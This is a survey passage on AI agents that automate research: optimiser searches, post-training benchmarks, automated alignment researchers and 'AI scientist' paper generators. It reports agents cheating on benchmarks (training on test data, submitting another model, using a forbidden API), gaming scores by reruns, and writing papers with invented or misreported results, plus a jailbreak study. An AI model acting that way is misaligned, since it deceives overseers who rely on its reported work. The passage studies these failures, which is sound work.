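| Search | One trial | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | Up to 20 minutes on one chip | 20,000–30,000 in each of several searches |
| DiscoPOP | Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model | About 100 |
| Disco103 | One player's training, with 206 in parallel | One continuous run of about 123,000 core-hours |
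| Li and colleagues | 5.8 GPU-hours in full, about 6 minutes for the first stage | 230 per task |
| Xia and colleagues | Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs | 64 |

The search by Li and colleagues used the least compute overall, at 87 GPU-hours per task, but it produced a separate algorithm for each task and gained little over strong code. Lion and DiscoRL used far more compute and produced rules that worked on a wide range of problems. Automated research may therefore succeed mainly on experiments that need little compute, but a search that needs a lot of compute in total can also succeed if there is enough money to pay for it. All five searches had a score that a computer could calculate, so they provide no evidence about loosely specified goals.

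An expensive search can still be worthwhile, because people pay for it once and can use the result many times. It pays for itself when

*computing spent on later training = search cost ÷ share of computing saved*

The search that found Lion used 3,000 chip-days. If Lion saved 10% of the computing in every later training run, it would save that much over 30,000 chip-days of training, which a large company can use in a few weeks. But if a rule saves nothing on large language models, as Lion's unchanged prediction error suggests, no amount of training them will make up for the computing used in the search.

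None of these rules is known to have become standard in large language models. Lion came closest to wide use, since Google adopted it for the model that predicts clicks on its search adverts. The optimiser Muon did spread from small experiments to much larger language models, but a person invented it. But leading laboratories publish little about their training recipes, so some may be using automatically discovered rules without outsiders knowing.

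## Agents that run post-training

Lion and DiscoRL came from searches for new learning rules. An agent that runs post-training usually relies on existing rules and has to decide how to apply them to a particular model.

### What the agent has to decide

The agent first chooses whether the model will learn from worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), from people's preferences, or by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Each of these needs data, which the agent can download, filter or generate. The agent must also decide how to evaluate each version of the model, what to change after a poor result, and when to stop. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoTrainess* that it must also keep training jobs stable and track its experiments over many hours.

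*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent lost more than half of its time by choosing too large a training set. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours on one H100 to make Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, better at writing short Python functions. It found public data, wrote a filter for examples that resembled the test problems, and began supervised training on about 203,000 examples. After almost six hours, the job timed out at 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the new model solved 28.7% of the test problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained on up to 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%. The agent's language model cost $4.62 and the GPU about $30.

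Agents also often stop too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three of their ten hours, and when Rank and colleagues offered 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth. But more time doesn't always help. Opus 4.5's average score levelled off after about five hours.

### PostTrainBench

The Gemma run was one of 28 tasks in PostTrainBench, which pairs four small pretrained models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with seven benchmarks. For each pair, the agent gets ten hours on one H100, internet access and a script that runs the benchmark, but no training code or data. It may not train on the test questions, alter the evaluation or submit a different model.

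Claude Opus 4.6 was the first leader, with an average of 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5% with no extra training, and the instruction-tuned versions released by their developers averaged 51.1%. Scores in the table are percentages, and the "prompted" column is for base models that saw a few worked examples in the prompt but had no extra training.

| Benchmark | Base | Prompted | Opus 4.6 | Official |
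|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
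| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training gained less:

*weight of a benchmark = 1 ÷ (official score − base score), scaled so that the weights add up to 1*

With these weights, closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds 6.2 points to the average. Opus 4.6 gained 15.7 points, including about 5.6 from function calling and 3.8 from GPQA. The GPQA gain is less impressive than it looks. Its questions are multiple choice, and base models score below the 25% expected from random guessing, largely because they give their answers in the wrong format.

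Prompting alone fixes much of this problem. The models Opus 4.6 trained scored 5.1 points higher than base models given a few examples in the prompt, and the function-calling benchmark accounts for all of that lead. On the other six benchmarks combined, ten hours of training did slightly worse than prompting.

### Scores since the first leader

Later agents have scored higher. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists its own test results alongside official results for version 1.1 of the benchmark, which was released in July to make cheating harder. *ANDES* (2026) adds a result for GLM-4.7 with a custom harness and a tool that generates training data. The last column of the table shows the share of the score gap between the base models and the official models that each agent closed.

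| Agent | Score | Source of the score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | Rank and colleagues | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | Official, version 1.1 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6% | Official, version 1.1 | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0% | Official, version 1.1 | 56% |
| GLM-4.7 with added tools | 33.4% | *ANDES* | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8% | Official, version 1.1 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4% | Gao and colleagues | 66% |

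Test conditions varied, so small differences in score mean little. Gao and colleagues gave their agents a structured workflow and pre-downloaded datasets, including some that earlier agents had used. This barely helped GPT-5.5, which scored 27.8% in their test. Newer models may well do better.

Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought going further would probably take reinforcement learning, new methods, or distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one's outputs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger model as a teacher in 10 of its 28 tasks, while GPT-5.5 never did. The rules allow this, but Gao and colleagues warn that it gives agents a relatively simple way to raise their scores.

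The strongest agents in these tests ran fewer experiments. GPT-5.5 made 522 training runs across the 28 tasks, and 21% of them led to an improvement. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 202 runs, and 49% of them led to an improvement.

Much of this skill seems easy to teach. GLM-4.7 scored no better than an untrained model before it got the tools in *ANDES*. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, on 324 recorded sessions in which stronger models had post-trained others. Its score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's. Targeted instructions fixed some mistakes better than others. In samples of 100 sessions by frontier models, they cut the number that used too little data from 22 to 3, but the number in which the trained model didn't stop at the end of its answer fell only from 23 to 14.

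### Beating the official model on one benchmark

Agents beat the developers' own models in three cases that Rank and colleagues highlight:

- On function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's version.
- An agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same benchmark, against 84% for the version by its developer, Hugging Face, which had specifically trained the model to use tools.
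- On GPQA, an agent took Gemma-3-4B to 33%, against 31% for Google's version.

The third result could easily be due to chance, since a two-point difference on 448 questions is smaller than the sampling error. The differences on function calling are much larger, and the agents produced them in ten GPU-hours, while official post-training takes thousands.

However, Google and Hugging Face had a harder job, because they needed one model that could chat, reason, write code, work in several languages and refuse harmful requests, and gains in one of these can damage another. A PostTrainBench agent produces a separate model for each benchmark, and nobody checks whether that model keeps its other abilities. The function-calling test is also narrow, since the model only has to read a request and a function description and write one correct call. A few hours of training on well-chosen examples can teach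 that format, but it isn't enough to make a good assistant.

Making a complete assistant is also becoming more expensive. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) says that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for groups with modest resources, much as pretraining had by early 2023. PostTrainBench therefore provides evidence about how agents perform on cheap, well-specified post-training, but very little evidence about how they would perform on the work that produces a general-purpose model.

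### Cheating

Rank and colleagues used a language model to check each run's code and data for cheating. Runs flagged for cheating received the base model's score. One round of audits flagged 23 cases across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 put ten copies of the whole GPQA test in its training data. Kimi K2.5 failed to train Qwen3-1.7B and submitted the official instruction-tuned version instead. Opus 4.6 copied coding problems from the test and, in one case, renamed the functions, which hid their origin.

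GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the function-calling test, whose public copy labels the questions as training data. Its 89% score on that benchmark is therefore credible only if the judge was right to clear the run that produced it. In another task, the agent noted early that it must not use OpenAI's paid API to generate data, but did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the agent's working memory.

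Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but their results are mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, while the much weaker Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 both cheated.

### Why agents fall back on supervised training

Every agent in the original PostTrainBench study relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, always after supervised training. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Most agents rewrote their training script several times, but they changed the data and settings rather than the method. *RSI-Prime* (2026) cites a similar finding from another study, in which agents could repair code and rerun training but rarely revised their first strategy.

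Supervised training may be a sensible choice with ten hours on one GPU, since it needs only a file of examples. Reinforcement learning also needs a way to generate attempts, score them and feed the results back into training, and a bug at any of these steps can ruin the run.

*Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues) tests whether agents can build such a system. Its six tasks fall into three levels, each adding a requirement. At the lowest level, the agent can train the model on fixed data with rewards from simple rules. At the highest, the model has to act in an environment while the training system collects its attempts and trains it on them.

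The most striking result was on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, where one agent raised the model's score from 5.97 to 93.28. The agent first gave the model a short round of supervised training, then trained it on new attempts in the game using GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task.

The supervised round would help because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts. Suppose the untrained model has a 6% chance of winning each game and makes eight attempts per group. All eight would fail about 61% of the time (0.94^8), so most groups would provide no training signal. If supervised training first raised the success rate to 30%, all eight would fail only about 6% of the time.

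Success on ALFWorld did not carry over to the other tasks. On DeepSearchQA, where the model has to find answers by searching, the gain was 2.75 points, within the noise. Reinforcement learning on new attempts produced the best final model only on ALFWorld, and supervised methods dominated overall. In the same harness, changing the language model behind the agent moved the gain on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 percentage points. The ALFWorld result shows that an agent can build a working reinforcement-learning system, but not that agents usually do.

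### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tests whether a model that improved on one score also behaves better elsewhere, which PostTrainBench does not. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to stop misbehaving. They chose ten failures: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

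For each failure, the search worked as follows:

1. Four agents read the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU.
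5. A separate program scored the model and added the result to a leaderboard that all five agents could see.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until progress stopped. They tried roughly 150 methods per failure, which took about 75 GPU-hours of training. The language model cost $4 an hour for each agent, or at most about $1,000 per failure.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each one, the evaluator calculated

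*share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)*

and then took the geometric mean, which falls sharply if any one benchmark does badly. Closing 60%, 60% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks gives 26%, where an ordinary average would give 42%. An agent therefore could not succeed by fixing just one version of the problem. Scores rose on all ten failures.

Most of the methods were familiar. For sycophancy, 98% of them had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference training. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner accepted only ideas that a judge considered novel, benchmark results were as good or better. In a separate audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

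The monitoring also found that 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the 39 became a reported result.

### Comparison with experienced researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents' search took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea.

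The people had a large disadvantage, because they never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost capabilities. People might have fixed this with a second attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore do not treat this as a direct contest, and suggest that agents could supply promising methods for people to refine.

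They also started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents didn't need a person to pick their starting point. Both groups read the same survey of published methods, however, so the result doesn't show that the agents could do without human research.

### Transfer beyond the score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran three tests of whether the gains extended beyond particular benchmarks. The first used a benchmark that the agents never saw. For example, the agents had worked on prompt injection in text tasks, but in the hidden benchmark the model operated software tools. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

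The second test was whether the agents' methods also worked on larger models. The deception method, found on a model with 2 billion parameters, also worked on one 4.5 times larger. The gains also persisted for the other failures, where the larger models were 1.8 to 4.7 times the original size. This is good evidence that the methods transfer to somewhat larger models, but even the largest of these is far smaller than a frontier model.

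The third test was an audit with the tool Petri. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new situations to provoke the failure, talked to the model for one, three or five turns, and graded the worst behaviour in each conversation. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length, at both model sizes. This audit is the strongest evidence that behaviour really changed, because the agents had not optimised for it and nobody had used it to pick the winners.

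The transfer seems to depend on how people set up the task. They chose several different measures of each failure, checked examples by hand and hid one test, so the agents started with a much better specification than a single score provides. When an agent optimised only one benchmark, its gains did not generalise.

The winning models became safer, but probably somewhat less useful. The capability check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten winning models, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but drops in all ten models are unlikely to be chance.

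In a final experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to train. This was a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is weaker evidence about transfer, because Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself.

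All of these failures show up within a few turns of conversation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect slower progress on failures that appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, because an agent would need many long runs to test whether a fix works.

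## What papers written by AI scientist systems contain

Agents that run post-training usually start with a benchmark score to improve. An "AI scientist" system also has to choose a question, design the experiments, interpret the results and write a paper. No program can reliably score all of this work, so these systems show how research agents perform when experiments are cheap but the goal is loosely defined.

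### From an idea to a finished paper

The best-known example is the AI Scientist from Sakana AI, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe the first version. People supply a template, which contains working code for a small training run and a blank conference paper. The system then works through four steps:

1. A language model proposes changes to the code, each with a plan and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and drops ideas that look too similar to published work.
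2. A coding assistant called Aider edits the code and runs up to five experiments. If one crashes, Aider reads the error message and tries again, up to four times. It takes notes after each experiment and plans the next.
3. Aider fills in the paper section by section from its notes and plots, and the system searches for work to cite.
4. A separate language-model reviewer scores the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

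Lu and colleagues wrote templates for three topics: diffusion models (which learn to turn random noise into data), small language models, and "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system produced 83 finished papers from 154 ideas, for about $750. A batch of around 50 ideas took 12 hours on eight H100s, or roughly two GPU-hours per idea, and the experiments used only a fraction of the GPUs' capacity. The automated reviewer gave the papers average scores of 3.4 to 4.1 out of 10, depending on the topic. Human reviewers give accepted NeurIPS papers an average of about 6.

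### Tree search in version 2

In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) removed the templates. Version 2 starts from a broad topic, writes its own code and downloads public datasets. It also replaces the single chain of experiments with a tree, in which each node holds a script and its results. If a script crashes or produces unclear plots, the system marks the node as buggy. It then expands several nodes in parallel, repairing some of the buggy ones and building on the working ones that a language model rates most promising.

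The search has four stages: building a working prototype, tuning, running the main experiments, and running ablations (removing parts of the method to see which ones matter). The system reruns the best node from each stage with new random seeds and uses it as the starting point for the next stage. The settings allow 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others, with at most an hour per experiment and 15 hours per paper.

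In version 2, a language model picks the best node by looking at the metrics, training curves and plots, so the search can favour an experiment that looks convincing over one that is correct. AlphaEvolve also searches many branches at once, but its evaluator computes a score for each program.

### Five projects

In one version 1 project, the system tested whether a diffusion model does better when one branch of the network handles overall shape and another handles detail. It trained small networks on four sets of two-dimensional points, one shaped like a dinosaur. The error fell by 12.8% on the dinosaur. On a pair of crescents it rose from 0.090 to 0.093, but the system reported this as a "3.3% improvement". Its paper also named the wrong type of GPU. More seriously, the detail branch received no extra detail, because the code expanded each point from two numbers to four and then used only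 two of them. Lu and colleagues suspect that the gain came from splitting the work between two sub-networks, a known technique called mixture of experts. They had written the template, chosen the datasets and picked this paper from the batch.

The best-known project from version 2 studied whether neural networks can learn to combine familiar parts in new ways. The system added a penalty for large changes between the embeddings of successive tokens and tested it on LSTMs, an older type of sequence model, using made-up arithmetic expressions. The penalty did not significantly improve results and sometimes made them worse. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%, which undermines the main measurement because examples a model has already seen can't test whether it handles new combinations. The paper also misdescribed which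 part of the network the penalty applied to, and one of its plots contradicted the text. People provided the workshop's theme, chose three of about 40 ideas, ran the system several times on each and selected the best manuscript for each. They did not edit the code or text.

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, has worked with a much larger model. Zhou (2025), in *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models*, presents Zochi's method for teaching a model several skills without letting one damage another. The method leaves the 7 billion parameters of Llama-2-7B unchanged and trains four small edits to the model's internal vectors, with a router that switches each edit on or off for each prompt. In total, it trains only about 700,000 parameters. Each edit replaces a vector *h* with

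*h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)*

where *R* picks out a few directions in *h*, and *W* and *b* set new values along them. On AlpacaEval, the edited model's answers beat the reference answers 93.9% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the best earlier method of this kind.

That is a large gain on one benchmark, but the explanation is weak. The paper attributes the gain to the separation between the edits, but its condition, *RRᵀ = I*, only makes the directions within a single edit perpendicular, so different edits could still overlap. The experiment also reports only one overall score, which can't show whether training one skill damages another. Human experts checked the code and results, made the final edits and drew the diagram. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports that people also had to approve Zochi's work at three points.

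Zochi's next paper, Tempest, examined whether chatbots' safety training holds up over several turns of conversation. Intology's *zochi publishes a paper* reports that the paper's method got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 almost every time. The experiments tested existing models. Intology says Zochi usually needs hours to test a method and days to produce a full paper. People chose the general subject, checked all the results and code, made the figures and answered the reviewers.

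The fifth project comes from *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*), which runs the version 2 design on newer models. OpenAI's o3 proposes ideas and Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code. In one run, the system tried slowing learning in certain weights to stop image classifiers from relying on shortcuts such as colour. It began with coloured handwritten digits, then added photographs of faces and birds and switched to a pretrained network. Much of the work went into repairing the experiment. For example, the system had to rebalance the data because some combinations of colour and digit had no examples.

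### The peer-review record

| System | Venue | Submitted | Passed review | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | None | 0 | – | – |
| AI Scientist v2 | ICLR 2025 workshop | 3 | 1 | Withdrawn, as agreed in advance |
| Zochi | ICLR 2025 workshops | At least 2 | 2 | Intology extended one of them for ACL |
| Zochi | ACL 2025 main conference | 1 | 1 | Published |

ICLR is a leading machine-learning conference, and ACL is a leading conference on language processing. Zochi's workshop papers were the fine-tuning paper and an early version of Tempest. *Zochi (Intology)* lists the fine-tuning paper among its acceptances.

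Sakana's three papers were among 43 the workshop reviewed. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. The arithmetic paper scored 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45%. The organisers told the team they would very probably have accepted it. The other two papers, on mislabelled training data and crop pests, scored too low to be accepted.

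The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while ICLR's main conference accepted 32%. At a 70% acceptance rate, three typical submissions would average about two acceptances, and would get one or none about 22% of the time. One acceptance out of three is no better than ordinary submissions would be expected to do, even though people had chosen the best manuscripts. The workshop had also asked for negative results, which suited a paper about an idea that failed. Sakana's own researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

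Zochi's ACL paper passed a much more selective review. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, about one in five. Intology reports that its paper's final review score was in the top 8.2%. However, Intology submitted only this paper, which it considered valuable enough, and people checked and defended it. This shows that a system with this much help can produce a good conference paper, but not how often it does so. Sakana's experiment doesn't establish that rate either, because Yamada and colleagues set out only to see whether at least one paper could pass.

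Acceptance is also weak evidence that the results are correct. The workshop reviewers asked for more intuition and for tests on other architectures and more realistic tasks, but did not report the overlap between training and test data. One of the two reviewers who let Sakana publish their comments selected a confidence rating meaning they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

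### An independent test of version 1

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, asked version 1 to reduce the energy that recommendation systems use. Their template trained a simple model on 100,000 film ratings and did not need a GPU. They supplied two ideas, and the system, running on GPT-4o, added ten more.

Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix. This is close to Sakana's own results with GPT-4o, in which experiments failed for about half of the ideas that passed the novelty check.

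The system labeled all twelve ideas novel, even though several were well known. One was micro-batching, an established way of splitting training data into small groups. Another was a recent method that Beel and colleagues had supplied, and the database contained papers on it under the same name. The novelty check runs keyword searches and treats an idea as new if it finds no clear match.

The seven finished papers had serious problems. Four contained wrong or invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". In one project, the system planned to test a model on two, three, four and five splits of the data, but its code always used two. The system then failed to rerun the standard method for comparison, so the new method appeared more accurate, a result that Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design. In another project, the system described a cut in training time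 from 116 to 115 seconds as a success in saving energy, although memory use had gone up.

Each paper took about $6 in language-model fees and 3.5 hours of human work, mostly by an undergraduate. The built-in reviewer rejected all seven papers but missed their most serious errors. It also rejected nine out of ten human-written papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted, so a rejection was weak evidence that a paper was bad.

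### Ideas before and after execution

A weak paper may come from a bad idea or from a good idea that the system carried out badly. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, separated these causes by having people do the experiments. They randomly gave each of 43 researchers an idea written by either a human expert or an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers did not know which. The researchers could adjust details such as the choice of dataset, but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper, and 58 experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

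The table compares these reviews with scores that other experts gave the same ideas before anyone tried them. All scores are out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but that difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. It becomes significant for the overall score if all 181 reviews count separately, but this overstates the evidence because several reviews cover the same project. The study shows that the AI ideas had looked better than they were, but not whether the human ideas were better in the end.

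This is a problem for any system that chooses ideas before testing them. Even expert reviewers' early scores were only weakly related to the later ones, and for AI ideas, the early and later excitement scores were negatively related. Version 1's scores for its own ideas are unlikely to be a better guide. The study tested only one agent, based on a 2024 model, and newer models may produce better ideas.

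### Errors that readers cannot see

Luo and colleagues tested whether AI scientist systems follow good research practice. They invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. They gave it to two open-source systems, AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory.

In one experiment, each system had to choose four of 20 benchmarks to evaluate its method. It was given only a random code for each benchmark and the best previous score, which was higher for easier benchmarks. The systems tended to choose benchmarks with high previous scores or the first few on the list. They did not favour the ones on which their methods did well, so this looks more like poor judgement than cherry-picking. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes created their own data or used only part of the data provided,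 without mentioning it in the paper.

The most serious problem was that both systems could see test scores when choosing which experiments to report, and they favoured experiments with high test scores even when the training or validation results were poor. As with the speedrun's reused validation text, the selected experiment will tend to look better than it is, and a reader who sees only that experiment can't correct for this. If 12 experiments each had a true accuracy of 70% and were tested on 1,000 examples, the best score would be about 2.4 percentage points too high on average, assuming independent chance errors.

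Luo and colleagues also had a language model look for such faults. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, and 74% when also given the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) gives updated figures of 53.7% and 81.5%, on cases where guessing would be right half the time. It also cites a study in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers. Adding automated reviewers will therefore do little unless they can see the system's logs and code.

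*SciIntegrity-Bench*, a 2026 audit, found that bad practice is still common when honest work is inconvenient. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* reports that 34.2% of 231 runs on the benchmark failed or produced flawed output. This figure does not estimate how often systems fabricate results in ordinary research, because the benchmark is designed to tempt them. It also defines fabrication broadly, to include choosing only the easiest benchmarks without admitting it.

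Newer systems fix some of these faults. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that starts from an existing paper and its code. In its papers, the system did not cite non-existent work or leak test data into training, but it misread some figures and described experiments it had never run. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) compared a finished report with the system's source code, settings, citations and recorded results, and found no substantive mismatches. Such a check can catch invented numbers, but numbers that match the logs can still come from a badly designed experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) covers numbers that are real but misattributed.

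### Why the experiments are so small

| Project | Cost of one experiment | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Two-branch diffusion model (v1) | Minutes, on toy data | A new method works better |
| Fewer data splits (v1, tested by Beel and colleagues) | Minutes, without a GPU | A cheaper procedure is good enough |
| Penalty on embedding changes (v2) | Up to an hour | An idea does not help |
| Edits to Llama-2-7B (Zochi) | Fine-tuning about 700,000 parameters | A new method works better |
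| Tempest (Zochi) | Conversations with existing models | Existing models have a weakness |
| Image shortcuts (2026) | Up to an hour | A new method works better |

Half of these projects claim that a new method improves a score, as do eight of the ten version 1 papers that Lu and colleagues selected for discussion. Such claims are the closest to a well-specified task, because the system can at least compute the score. The explanations are often weaker. The main numbers in the diffusion paper matched the logs, but its account of why the method worked did not match the code. One of the grokking papers proposed compression as an explanation for grokking, but measured compression by counting parameters above a threshold. It also included an invented plot.

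We can infer little about the system's ability from the small scale of version 1's experiments, because people wrote the templates and chose the data. The built-in reviewer criticised the diffusion paper for using only simple two-dimensional data, but the system had no way to download other data. Lu and colleagues say they kept the experiments small because they had limited computing power.

Version 2 had no template, but it was instructed to propose only work that an academic laboratory could afford, and it had to finish each experiment within an hour. The original plan for its arithmetic paper included machine translation and turning questions into database queries, but the finished paper covers neither. This is only one case, but it suggests that the system also had trouble carrying out larger projects.

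The *Nature* article by Lu and colleagues provides evidence that model ability and experiment budget both affect paper scores. Papers scored higher when the system ran on newer models, and the model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Scores also rose as the system ran more experiments per paper, from about five to thirty, though the averages stayed between 3.2 and 4.0. But an automated reviewer gave these scores, and it had accepted 52% of the 2025 conference papers that people rejected. The one-hour limit also stayed in place, so the system ran more experiments but not larger ones. The design of the harness may matter too, since in *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), version 2 did worse than plain coding agents with the same model and time.

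A larger budget would not have prevented the worst errors. Beel and colleagues' model took about two minutes to train, so rerunning the standard method would have taken little compute, and checking for overlap between training and test data requires no training. These failures suggest that low experiment cost is not enough for agents to succeed. The systems had no check that reliably stopped papers with wrong conclusions, unlike the tests that catch kernels with wrong answers. Most of the systems ran on models from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

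## Long projects and expensive experiments

The AI scientist systems rarely ran an experiment for more than an hour. Most benchmarks of longer projects also use short experiments, so the best evidence on experiments that take hours comes from work on Amazon's book recommendations.

### AutoLab

AutoLab, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, has 36 tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In fifteen, the agent must speed up ordinary systems code, such as sorting or encryption. Ten are puzzles, seven involve model development, and four involve GPU kernels. In one model-development task, the agent has 12 hours on one H100 to pretrain a language model on about 118 million tokens. Every task starts from working but deliberately weak code, and an expert has written a better version that the agent never sees.

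For tasks about speed, the score is

*score = ½ × log(starting time ÷ agent's time) ÷ log(starting time ÷ expert's time)*

with a maximum of 1, so matching the expert scores 0.5. In one task, the starting code took 750 milliseconds to compute attention on an ordinary processor, and the expert's took 100. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 18 milliseconds after 44 rounds of editing and measuring in about 40 minutes, which scores 0.93. Tasks with a bounded measure of quality, such as accuracy, use a linear scale on which matching the expert scores 1.

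In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven newer models three times on each task, 756 runs in total. Every model used the same harness, Claude Code. Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.739, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest, 0.502.

| Family | Opus 4.7, average | All seven models, average | All seven models, best of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
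| Model development | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Systems code | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| GPU kernels | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

Agents scored higher on model development, where each trial requires training or running a model, than on kernels, which they can test in seconds. The two scores use different scales, so this may not be evidence against the hypothesis that agents do best when experiments take little time and compute. A kernel score of 0.43 is close to the expert's level, while a model-development score of 0.63, on a linear scale, is 63% of the way to it. The model-development tasks also use small models and short training runs so that agents can try several ideas.

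Li and colleagues scored each run on how reliably the agent produced working changes, and on how well it kept its best result and recovered from setbacks. In model development, agents scored 0.985 for working changes but only 0.743 for keeping and recovering progress. On kernels, they scored 0.924 for keeping and recovering progress, but had more trouble finding good ideas and getting them to work.

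### Stopping early and running out of time

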